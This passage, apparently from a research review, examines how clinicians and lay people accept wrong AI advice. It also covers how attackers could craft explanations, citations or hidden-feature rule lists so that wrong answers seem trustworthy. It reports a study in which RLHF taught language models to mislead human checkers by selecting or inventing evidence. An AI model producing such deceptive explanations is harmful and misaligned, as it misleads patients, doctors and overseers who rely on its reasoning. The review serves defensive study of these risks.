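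A better measure is discrimination, the rate at which users accept right advice minus the rate at which they accept wrong advice. If users accept 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, their discrimination is 20 points. If adding an explanation raises those rates to 90% and 75%, users trust the system more, but their discrimination falls to 15 points.

An ordinary trial could easily miss that an explanation also makes users accept more wrong answers. If the model is right in 960 of 1,000 cases, the explanation makes users accept 96 more right answers and only six more wrong ones, so it looks like an improvement. Under attack, most of the answers are wrong, so the explanation adds more accepted wrong answers than right ones. If an attack fools the model 98% of the time and users without the explanation accept 60% of the resulting errors, the attack succeeds about 59% of the time ($0.98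 \times 0.60 = 0.588$). With the explanation, it succeeds about 74% of the time.

This calculation works only if the acceptance rate comes from the same kind of error that the attack produces. In the dog-breed test by Nguyen and colleagues, participants who saw only a confidence score accepted the network's own mistakes almost twice as often as mistakes caused by an attack. The rates below are therefore only rough guides to what an attack would achieve.

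### Physicians who see the advice first

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, and then gave their own diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, two of which were wrong. Some participants believed the advice came from an AI system, while others believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

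Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and another 28% were right both times. Among the other physicians, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. These shares imply that, when given wrong advice, radiologists made a wrong diagnosis about 50% of the time and the other physicians about 62% of the time. Some of them would have made a mistake without any advice, but Gaube and colleagues did not test them unaided.

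Radiologists rated the wrong advice clearly worse than the right advice, while the other physicians rated it only slightly worse. Radiologists also gave lower ratings to advice labelled as coming from AI, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnostic accuracy. A doctor's stated distrust of AI may therefore be a poor predictor of how the doctor will act on its advice.

Gaube and colleagues call physicians who were wrong in both cases "susceptible", but two cases are too few to identify who is gullible. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of a mistake in each case, a quarter would have been wrong in both, close to the 28% observed. This may be why none of the traits the researchers measured, including years of experience and attitudes to the profession, predicted who was susceptible.

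Experience mattered more in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In this study, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that guides what doctors do next. For each image, the researchers chose a category and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The system also displayed a heat map, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

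The table compares the two studies. The last column gives minimum figures because it counts every wrong answer after wrong advice as acceptance, although some readers may have made a different mistake. The X-ray figures are approximate, calculated from Gaube and colleagues' reported results.

| Readers | Right after right advice | Wrong after wrong advice | Discrimination, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
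| Chest X-rays: internal and emergency physicians | 75% | 62% | 13 points |
| Chest X-rays: radiologists | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Mammograms: 11 inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 80.2% | about 0 |
| Mammograms: 11 moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 75.2% | 6 points |
| Mammograms: 5 very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 54.5% | 28 points |

Experts did better in both studies, but even the best groups answered wrongly about half the time after wrong advice. When the advice on the mammograms was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital would have seen little difference between them until the system began to fail.

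The mammography figures probably overstate the danger to patients. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be hard to tell apart, and a reader can choose the wrong one without missing a cancer. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category, an error that leads to unnecessary tests more often than to missed disease. The most experienced group also had only five members.

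In a smaller test, wrong advice had no measured effect on very experienced readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports on nine readers who looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With 30 readings per group, the test could have missed a small effect on very experienced readers, but probably not one as large as the effect in the mammography study.

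The aneurysm errors may have been easier to check. In the sample cases, the AI had marked normal variants of the arteries, such as a vessel that splits and rejoins. A specialist may know these variants well enough to explain what the AI had found. A BI-RADS category is more a matter of degree, so a reader who disagrees with the AI by one category has less evidence to cite.

### Physicians who answer first

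If users answer before they see the advice, researchers can count how often users abandon a right answer for a wrong one. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl and Rinner, 2020) did this with 302 people from 41 countries, including 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatologists in training and 38 general practitioners. Participants assigned photographs of skin lesions to one of seven diagnoses, first alone and then with a neural network's help. When they saw the network's probability for each diagnosis, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

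The researchers then tested the effect of a network failure, and they name adversarial attacks as a possible but remote cause. For some images, they rearranged the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked highest. Among the 155 people in this test, the median change in accuracy was a gain of 9.5 percentage points with the unaltered probabilities and a loss of 6.3 points with the altered ones. All experience groups, from less than one year to more than ten, did worse with the faulty advice than alone.

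A loss of 6.3 points is much smaller than the effects on mammograms. One reason may be that participants had already committed to an answer. Another is that the wrong diagnosis was random. A dermatologist who sees a mole and reads "vascular lesion" can easily reject the advice, whereas an attacker would choose a diagnosis that resembles the true one. The faulty advice also came without a heat map or similar cases, and Tschandl and Rinner did not establish whether explanations would reduce the damage.

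With the unaltered network, the least experienced participants changed their diagnosis in 26.0% of cases, while experts changed theirs in 14.7%. The less experienced also gained more from the advice. Later studies found the same pattern. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), help from an AI model raised accuracy by 17% among the least competent clinicians and by 6% among the most competent.

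This gain may also come with more false alarms from general practitioners and other generalists. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, reports that AI raised the share of skin cancers that generalists caught from 64.6% to 92.5%, but reduced the share of harmless lesions they correctly cleared by 6.3%. Expert dermatologists caught only slightly more cancers with AI (86.3%, up from 84.2%) and cleared at least as many harmless lesions as before.

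A non-expert who follows a good model is usually being sensible. If the model is right more often than they are and they cannot tell when it is wrong, they will make fewer mistakes by agreeing with it. An attacker exploits this by making the model wrong in a particular case without giving the user any sign that the case is unusual.

### Do explanations help users notice a wrong answer?

A heat map should be most useful when it shows that a model has used the wrong evidence. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw predictions from a standard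 model for some patients and from a model trained to be biased for others. One biased model predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

| Advice | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. Heat maps recovered 2.3 of the percentage points lost to the biased model, but this difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could range from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the maps may have helped somewhat.

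Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heat maps, which nobody had manipulated, highlighted irrelevant features such as the low bone density of patients over 80. Clinicians could therefore see the evidence of error that an attacker would try to hide, yet most of the harm from the wrong advice remained. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand what the map means as well as see it. An attacker may gain little from controlling the heat map against users like these, because an unaltered map would not reveal the attack to them. The study did not compare these clinicians with radiologists, who might have found the highlighted bones more suspicious.

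The type of explanation also affects how people use advice. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant, some of it wrong. A "local" explanation marked the relevant area of the X-ray, while a "global" one showed similar images from earlier patients. Paul Yi, one of the researchers, told Applied Radiology that local explanations made both radiologists and other physicians trust the advice more quickly, whether or not it was right (*Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*). The type of explanation affected trust and diagnostic performance even when physicians were not aware of it.

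In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians only correct advice, with or without an explanatory mark on the X-ray. The mark raised accuracy by 5.7% among internal and emergency physicians, who then did about as well as radiologists. Radiologists' 3.4% gain was not statistically significant, though the mark seemed to help them considerably on one difficult case. Because all the advice was correct, the experiment cannot show whether the mark helped physicians tell right advice from wrong or only made them agree more.

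Heat maps have also done little to help experts in more ordinary use. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

The most direct evidence on explanations that fit a wrong answer comes from a study of bird identification. Morrison and colleagues, in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), recruited 136 people, mostly from environmental and birdwatching groups or related lines of work. They used a short identification test to divide participants into 83 experts, who scored 84% on average, and 53 non-experts, who scored 39%. Participants then identified 12 birds from photographs, saw the AI's answer and an explanation,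 and answered again. The AI was wrong about six of the 12 birds. About half of the participants saw three similar photographs as the explanation, and the rest saw a sentence describing the bird.

Experts resisted wrong advice more often than non-experts, but their resistance depended heavily on the photographs used to explain the AI's answer. When experts had identified a bird correctly and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 57% of the time if the photographs did not fit the AI's label, but only 29% of the time if all three showed the species the AI had named.

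The same kind of explanation also increased how often experts switched to the AI's answer when it was right, by 16 points, although the evidence for that increase is weaker. Because it raised their acceptance of wrong answers by 28 points, their discrimination between right and wrong answers fell by about 12 points, much as in the invented example above. Written descriptions that fitted the AI's label did not differ significantly in effect from those that did not fit. Adding words such as "definitely" or "might be" made no measurable difference either.

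Some of the photographs that did not fit the AI's answer showed the correct species. In one case, the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, but all three photographs in its explanation showed Tennessee warblers. The explanation may have helped an expert who kept the right answer in that case. The 57% figure therefore partly reflects help from explanations that no attacker controlled, and an attacker who controls the photographs would remove that help.

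*Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports a similar effect with medical images, where correct explanations misled users into agreeing with an incorrect AI. An accurate description of an image can make a diagnosis seem credible even when the diagnosis does not follow from it. When the AI was right, explanations with many mistakes discouraged users from following its advice. Explanations helped when their accuracy matched that of the answer, but a joint attack removes this match.

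Wrong AI advice can harm non-experts even after they stop using the system. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a later experiment in which people classified architectural styles with the help of written explanations. Wrong explanations made them less accurate both while they worked with the AI and when they later worked alone. A user who learns from the system's explanations may therefore become easier to deceive next time.

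Other researchers found that explanations had no effect or helped. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared people who made decisions alone, with an AI prediction, or with both a prediction and an explanation. People had some ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones, but explanations did not significantly change it. This is evidence against both the hope that explanations expose errors and the fear that they always hide them.

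*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025) studied ordinary people trying to understand radiology reports. When both they and the AI had been wrong, participants moved towards the correct answer after they saw the explanation for the AI's wrong prediction. The researchers think the explanation made people reflect on their own decision. This is the opposite of human error confirmation, in which the model's agreement removes the user's reason to think again. The benefit depends on the explanation containing something worth reflecting on, and an attacker would try to supply one that does not.

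### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can give a reason in fluent prose, which may sound more certain than the evidence warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as a plausible concern that the studies it found had not tested directly. The recent experiments show where such advice affects physicians, but most do not isolate the effect of its style.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) examines both how physicians classify an image and what they decide to do next. Radiologists in training assessed breast images and saw risk estimates from a language model, some of which were wrong. The wrong estimates had no statistically significant effect on how accurately the trainees assigned BI-RADS categories, but the trainees chose the right next step for the patient significantly less often. When they had identified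 the correct category, they still followed the wrong estimate in their management plan 19.4% of the time. They chose a wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations.

These trainees could read the image but still followed the wrong advice when deciding what to do. Studies that count only diagnoses would miss this. It also suggests that an attacker may not need to convince a doctor that a suspicious lump looks benign, if a low risk score is enough to make the doctor cancel the biopsy.

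*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a more favourable result from varying the format of advice given to radiologists. According to the news summary *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, one group received a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another received five possible diagnoses, and a third received a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. GPT-4, a model from 2023, wrote the advice, and the researchers left its mistakes in. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were the most accurate.

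The argument may have helped users find the step where the model went wrong. It may also have made them accept more advice, right or wrong, which would raise accuracy as long as the model was usually right. Overall accuracy doesn't show which of these happened. The difference matters for an attack because the first effect would help users reject a wrong prediction, while the second would make them more likely to accept it.

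Physicians do not always defer to language models. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. The physicians evidently made too little use of the model's correct answers. Accepting so little of its advice would protect them against an attack, but they would also lose most of the benefit of using it.

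A real-world trial also found no sign of uncritical copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared the clinical notes of specialists who had a chatbot's help with those of specialists who did not. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the chatbot did not systematically change practice. It is weaker evidence about whether doctors copied the chatbot's errors, because the comparison did not single out cases in which the chatbot was wrong, and a doctor who copied correct advice would often write the same note as one who reached the conclusion alone.

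### What expertise protects against

Domain expertise protects users best against wrong AI advice when their own answer is definite and easy to defend, as with the harmless artery variants that very experienced readers recognised. It helps less with distinctions of degree, such as neighbouring BI-RADS categories, and with look-alike species for which the system supplies three matching photographs.

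Experts are also vulnerable where their training has known gaps. In the 2021 chest X-ray study, wrong advice was especially harmful in two cases with disease behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss it. In these cases, the advice matched the mistake physicians were already likely to make. If an attacker chose such cases, experts would accept the wrong advice much more often than average.

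*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify, and that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong AI advice. These findings may partly overlap, since a trainee may be unable to check a case that a specialist can check in seconds.

Confidence explains some of the difference between experts and novices. When the skin-cancer network disagreed with an expert's first diagnosis, the expert switched 30% of the time if confident and 54% of the time if not. The least experienced participants tended to switch even when they were confident. Tschandl and Rinner inferred confidence from how quickly people answered rather than asking them, so "confident" may partly mean that the image was easy.

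Doubt alone does not stop people from accepting wrong advice. In the 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues, both radiologists and other physicians were less confident when their diagnosis was wrong, but they gave it anyway. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that inexperienced mammogram readers were less confident in their ratings than their colleagues and followed wrong suggestions the most, perhaps because doubt leads novices to trust the system more.

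There is less evidence about time pressure. In the mammography study, both inexperienced and experienced readers spent less time on each image as the experiment went on, which may reflect growing trust, practice or fatigue. None of the experiments described here assigned readers different time limits, so they cannot show whether working in a busy clinic would make experts as likely as novices to follow wrong advice. People may also be more careless in an online test than with a real patient, though some physicians in the 2021 study rejected all the wrong advice under the same conditions.

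Years of experience are only a rough measure of skill. They clearly separated the groups for mammograms and aneurysms, but did not predict susceptibility among the chest X-ray readers. They also did not clearly separate the groups in the skin-cancer test with faulty advice, where every group lost accuracy. Morrison and colleagues measured skill directly and found a clear advantage for experts, yet the same experts abandoned most of their correct answers when the photographs matched the AI's label. Cognitive style may also matter. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) found in *Imperfections of XAI* that it affected people's decisions with different types of explanation.

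## Misleading explanations that keep users trusting a wrong answer

An attacker who can change only the explanation may control the software that generates it, or may be the company selling the model. Such attacks are one half of a joint attack on the prediction and the explanation, and they show how much a well-chosen explanation alone can increase people's trust in something they would otherwise reject.

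### Hiding what a model relies on

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked people to decide whether to trust a whole model rather than a single answer. The model predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should use and which it should ignore. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. They then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted.

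The model was a list of readable rules, so some students could inspect it directly. Others saw one of three explanations, each a different list of rules that imitated the model's predictions. All said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model's predictions | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
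| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four facts | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the two wanted facts, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

An explanation can omit race and still match the model's predictions, because other facts about a defendant carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an extreme case in which two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal. The model's rule is $x_2 \ge 0$ and the explanation's rule is $x_1 \ge 0$, so they always agree, even though the model never uses $x_1$. In real data, the features match less closely, as when a postcode partly reveals a person's race. High agreement, which researchers call fidelity, therefore does not guarantee that an explanation gives the model's real reasons.

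Only 41 students took part in this final test, about ten per group. Lakkaraju and Bastani describe the result as a 9.8-fold increase in trust, but the baseline of 9.1% probably represents one student out of eleven. The difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance, though the contrast between the explanations with and without race and gender is too large for that.

All the students said they had some knowledge of bail decisions, and 16 claimed in-depth knowledge. Their knowledge did not protect them, because they applied sound standards to a false account of the model. It even helped the attack, because the researchers used it to decide what to hide. Asking questions may offer more protection. When six other students could explore different explanations, for instance by asking how the model treated defendants of different races, only one trusted the model. But six is a very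 small sample, and an attacker who controls the explanations could also control the replies.

### Persuasive text for a wrong answer

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied single answers with written explanations. In its threat model, the attacker can change how the explanation presents the model's answer, but not the answer itself or the question. The attacker could insert instructions into the model's prompt, train the model on manipulated examples, or rewrite the explanation before it reaches the screen. The paper's scenarios include a hospital tool whose explanations all follow a central template and a financial assistant that displays its explanations on a web page. Because the attack does not produce the wrong answer, the attacker has to wait for a mistake or cause one by other means.

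Fan and colleagues vary the explanation along four dimensions:

- **Reasoning.** The text may say what would have changed the answer, name the decisive features, draw an analogy, argue step by step, admit uncertainty or reframe the question. The plain version does none of these.
- **Evidence.** The text may offer citations and statistics, an equation or proof, or only a vague reference to patterns the model has learned.
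- **Tone.** This can be flattering, sympathetic or neutral.
- **Presentation.** The text may be plain, or it may use bold type, bullet points or tables.

With seven kinds of reasoning, three of evidence, three of tone and two of presentation, there are 126 combinations. To measure the effect of a combination $s$ on a question $q$, they define the trust miscalibration gap:

$$\Delta T(q,s) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[T(u,q,e_A(q,s))\big] - \mathbb{E}_u\big[T(u,q,e_B(q))\big].$$

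Here $T$ is the trust that user $u$ reports on a scale from 1 to 7, $e_A$ is the attacker's explanation, $e_B$ is a benign one, and $\mathbb{E}_u$ is the average over users. In the experiment, the attacker's explanations supported wrong answers and the benign ones supported right answers. If users rate their trust at an average of 4.5 for the wrong answers and 5.0 for the right ones, the gap is −0.5. A gap of zero means they trust both equally. The measure resembles discrimination with the sign reversed, but it uses ratings instead of accepted answers.

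The 205 participants came from an American university and an online marketplace for small jobs. Each saw 40 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge in many subjects. Every question came with an AI answer and an explanation, and 30 of the answers were wrong. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B write the explanations, telling it which answer to defend and in what style, and discarded those that another model rated least convincing. Participants rated their trust and then chose a reason for the rating.

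| Main reason for the rating | Share of ratings, wrong / right answers | Trust, wrong answers | Trust, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation was convincing or unconvincing | 65.0% / 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Confident in the answer, regardless of the explanation | 19.9% / 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| General trust or distrust of AI | 14.4% / 10.6% | 4.03 | 3.98 |

When participants relied on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. Those who were confident in the answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better, but their average trust in wrong answers was still above the middle of the scale. Fan and colleagues treat this confidence as reliance on prior knowledge. Some of these participants may have believed the same wrong answer that the AI gave, as in human error confirmation.

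The difference between wrong and right answers also depended on the question's difficulty, as rated by GPT-4o. The figures for right answers to medium and hard questions are calculated from the reported regression.

| Questions | Trust, wrong answers | Trust, right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
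| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

People noticed many of the wrong answers to easy questions, but they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones when the questions were hard or were about medicine or business. This fits the idea that explanations influence users most when they cannot check the answer. The medical result is a reason for concern about patients who ask a chatbot for advice, but it is weak evidence about doctors, who could have answered many of these questions themselves.

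### How much of this is persuasion?

Across all ratings in Fan and colleagues' study, trust averaged about 4.43 for wrong answers and about 4.80 for right ones, a statistically significant difference of 0.37. Right answers were unevenly spread across subjects, and the difference is about 0.45 if each subject counts equally. Fan and colleagues summarise their findings as "nearly identical trust" for adversarial and benign explanations, but that is true only of the ratings that participants based on the explanation.

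The near-equality is partly a result of how the researchers divided the data. Participants gave their reason after seeing the answer, so someone who recognised a wrong answer would often choose "confident in the answer" and drop out of the group that relied on explanations. The people left in that group were disproportionately those who did not know the answer, and one would expect them to trust right and wrong answers about equally, whatever the style of the text.

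A more basic problem is that the two conditions differ in both the answer and the explanation. Suppose participants would rate a wrong answer 4.5 whether its explanation was bland or persuasive. Framing would then have no effect, yet the gap would look just as alarming. To isolate framing, researchers have to keep the wrong answer fixed and change only the text. Li and Yin kept the AI's recommendation fixed and recorded people's decisions. They also found that the same method could improve decisions in most tasks when used to steer people towards right answers.

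Fan and colleagues recorded only ratings, and on the sample screen in their paper, participants rate how much they trust the explanation, not the answer. A person could find an explanation well argued and still choose another option, so the study does not show how many people would have acted on the wrong answers.

The comparison of styles gives more direct evidence about framing. Participants trusted explanations with citations and statistics more than those without in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone generally did better than flattery or sympathy. Fan and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous explanations resemble expert communication. The citation result supports this, but their ranking of style combinations is weak evidence. A neutral tone appeared in six of the ten most effective combinations and also in six of the ten least effective. The ten least effective all used equations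 or proofs, which the researchers allowed only in mathematics and logic. Participants distrusted wrong answers in those subjects anyway, so the subject may explain the low ranking. Each combination also averaged only about 45 ratings of wrong answers, so chance could explain much of the order.

The paper's claim that education increases resistance needs a similar correction, because trust in wrong answers barely changed with education. People whose education ended with high school rated their trust in wrong answers at 4.37 on average. The average was 4.54 for those with some college, 4.38 for both bachelor's and master's degrees, and 4.34 for the seven people with doctorates or professional degrees. Trust in right answers rose from 4.63 among high-school graduates to 4.97 among people with master's degrees. More educated people were therefore better at distinguishing right answers from wrong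 ones, but they would have trusted an attacker who supplied only wrong answers about as much as less educated people would.

Age showed no simple pattern either. Participants aged 18 to 24 distinguished least between right and wrong answers, but those aged 55 to 64 gave wrong answers the highest ratings of any age group. Familiarity with AI brought no clear benefit. People who were slightly, moderately and very familiar with it rated wrong answers 4.31, 4.44 and 4.46, respectively. None of these traits is a measure of domain expertise, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study trained professionals.

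Participants also saw three wrong answers for every right one, whereas a careful attacker would interfere only occasionally. Average trust fell by about 0.2 points over the 40 questions. After a participant had distrusted ten answers in a row, trust in the next one averaged about 2. This does not prove that repeated attacks made people suspicious, because a participant who distrusted everything from the start would also produce long runs of low ratings.

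### What an explanation adds to a wrong answer

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues separated the effect of an AI's explanation from the effect of its answer. They showed 1,192 Americans 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia. Participants rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI verdict and could then revise their rating. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

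A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72. The verdict alone accounted for about 70% of the total effect in both cases, so controlling the verdict matters more to an attacker than controlling the explanation.

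Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. This may be partly because honest explanations had less room to change them. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point but down by three. The trivia results also need some caution, because one example in the paper treats it as true that an aeroplane's black box is black, and classes the correct explanation, that it is bright orange, as deceptive.

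Danry and colleagues found that after a deceptive explanation, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline believed false headlines slightly more than others did. The study did not test what participants knew, so this may reflect overconfidence. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected from deceptive explanations.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured decisions instead of beliefs. They asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true, using claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Some workers had no help, some read passages from Wikipedia, and some read an explanation GPT-3.5 had written from those passages. Nobody had induced the model's mistakes or tried to make them persuasive.

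| Help | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and AI explanation | 87% | 43% |

All rows, including those without explanations, cover the same two sets of claims. The explanations helped participants a great deal when they were right and made them less accurate than a coin toss when they were wrong. Participants spent about one minute per claim with the explanations and two and a half with the passages. By these averages, relying on the explanation works better than reading the passages only if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right about 78% of the time.

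People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. One explanation rejected a claim about the death and burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes, then confirmed both the state where he died and the state where he was buried. In the headline experiment, deceptive explanations were also less persuasive when the verdict did not follow from the reasons given. Spotting either flaw requires little knowledge of the subject. But an attacker can look for such flaws before anyone sees the text, so people would probably find fewer of them in a deliberate attack.

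Si and colleagues also showed some participants one argument for each claim and one against it. This raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the others.

Newer language models can persuade people either for or against a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model told to argue for or against it. Several frontier models substantially changed average belief in the direction they had been told to argue, and arguing for the truth was not consistently more effective. Participants who heard arguments for the theory reported more trust in AI than those who heard arguments against it. A later correction reversed the effect. These whole conversations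 may persuade more than a short explanation beside an answer.

### Text and citations shown to physicians

People with medical training respond to fluent text too. *Fool Me Once?* tested 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 cases with AI advice that was wrong 30% of the time. They saw no explanation for a quarter of the cases, and a heat map, a written explanation or both for the rest. The model that wrote the explanations was trained on real radiology reports, so it described findings much as a radiologist would.

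When the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text explanations than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with the two together. Participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with wrong advice when the accompanying text contained a relatively large amount of correct information than when they saw no explanation.

Participants nevertheless rated text explanations best on all five qualities the researchers asked about. They also thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both gave equally accurate advice. An attacker who can choose the format would therefore choose text.

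Doctors' agreement with an explained diagnosis is not good evidence that the explanation is sound. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests how well language models give second opinions, cites an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses shown, even though the explanations had significant errors.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant recent evidence on specialists. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after specialist training, used an assistant built on Llama 4 that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians answered each question alone, saw the assistant's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and then answered again. Their accuracy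 rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the cases in which either the physician or the assistant was right and the other was wrong.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician corrected the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept the answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

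Specialists who began with the right answer almost always kept it when the sources seemed irrelevant, but usually gave it up when a source seemed to support the assistant's answer. The sources were normally informative, since the assistant was right about 93% of the time when most physicians judged that a source supported its answer, and about 66% of the time otherwise. An attacker could exploit physicians' reliance on sources by choosing a genuine one that appears to support the wrong answer. The physician might then check the citation, find the passage and become more confident in the wrong answer.

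The second row rests on only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely to see a source as supportive, and some questions may have been harder. Still, the pattern matches the behavior of the birdwatchers who abandoned right answers when the photographs fitted the AI's label, and the general public's preference for citations in Fan and colleagues' study. But the dermatologists saw only the assistant's ordinary mistakes, not explanations an attacker had written to deceive them.

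### Convincing mistakes without an attacker

Developers can accidentally make wrong answers more persuasive. They commonly train language models on human feedback, adjusting them to produce outputs that people rate more highly. If the raters cannot tell a right answer from one that only looks right, the training rewards both.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that people approved more of a model's answers about long texts and more of its computer programs after RLHF, although these outputs were hardly more accurate. In one version of the reading task, people who had three minutes to check each answer accepted 65% of the wrong ones, up from 41% before training. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, although nobody had told it to mislead. These were small models from 2023, and the judges worked under strict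 time limits, so the figures may not apply to current systems. If ordinary training has this effect, an attacker who can make a model give a wrong answer may not need to write a persuasive explanation for it, because the model will supply one.

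## Defences and what they leave for the user to check

Developers can train the model to resist attacks, hospitals and insurers can protect images on their way to the model, and designers can change how people use its answers. Nearly all of these measures still leave the user to judge some cases, and the knowledge needed to do so varies a lot.

### Training the model on attacked images

Adversarial training addresses ordinary adversarial noise. For each training image, the developer uses PGD to find a small change that greatly increases the model's error, then trains the model to give the right answer anyway. Formally, the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

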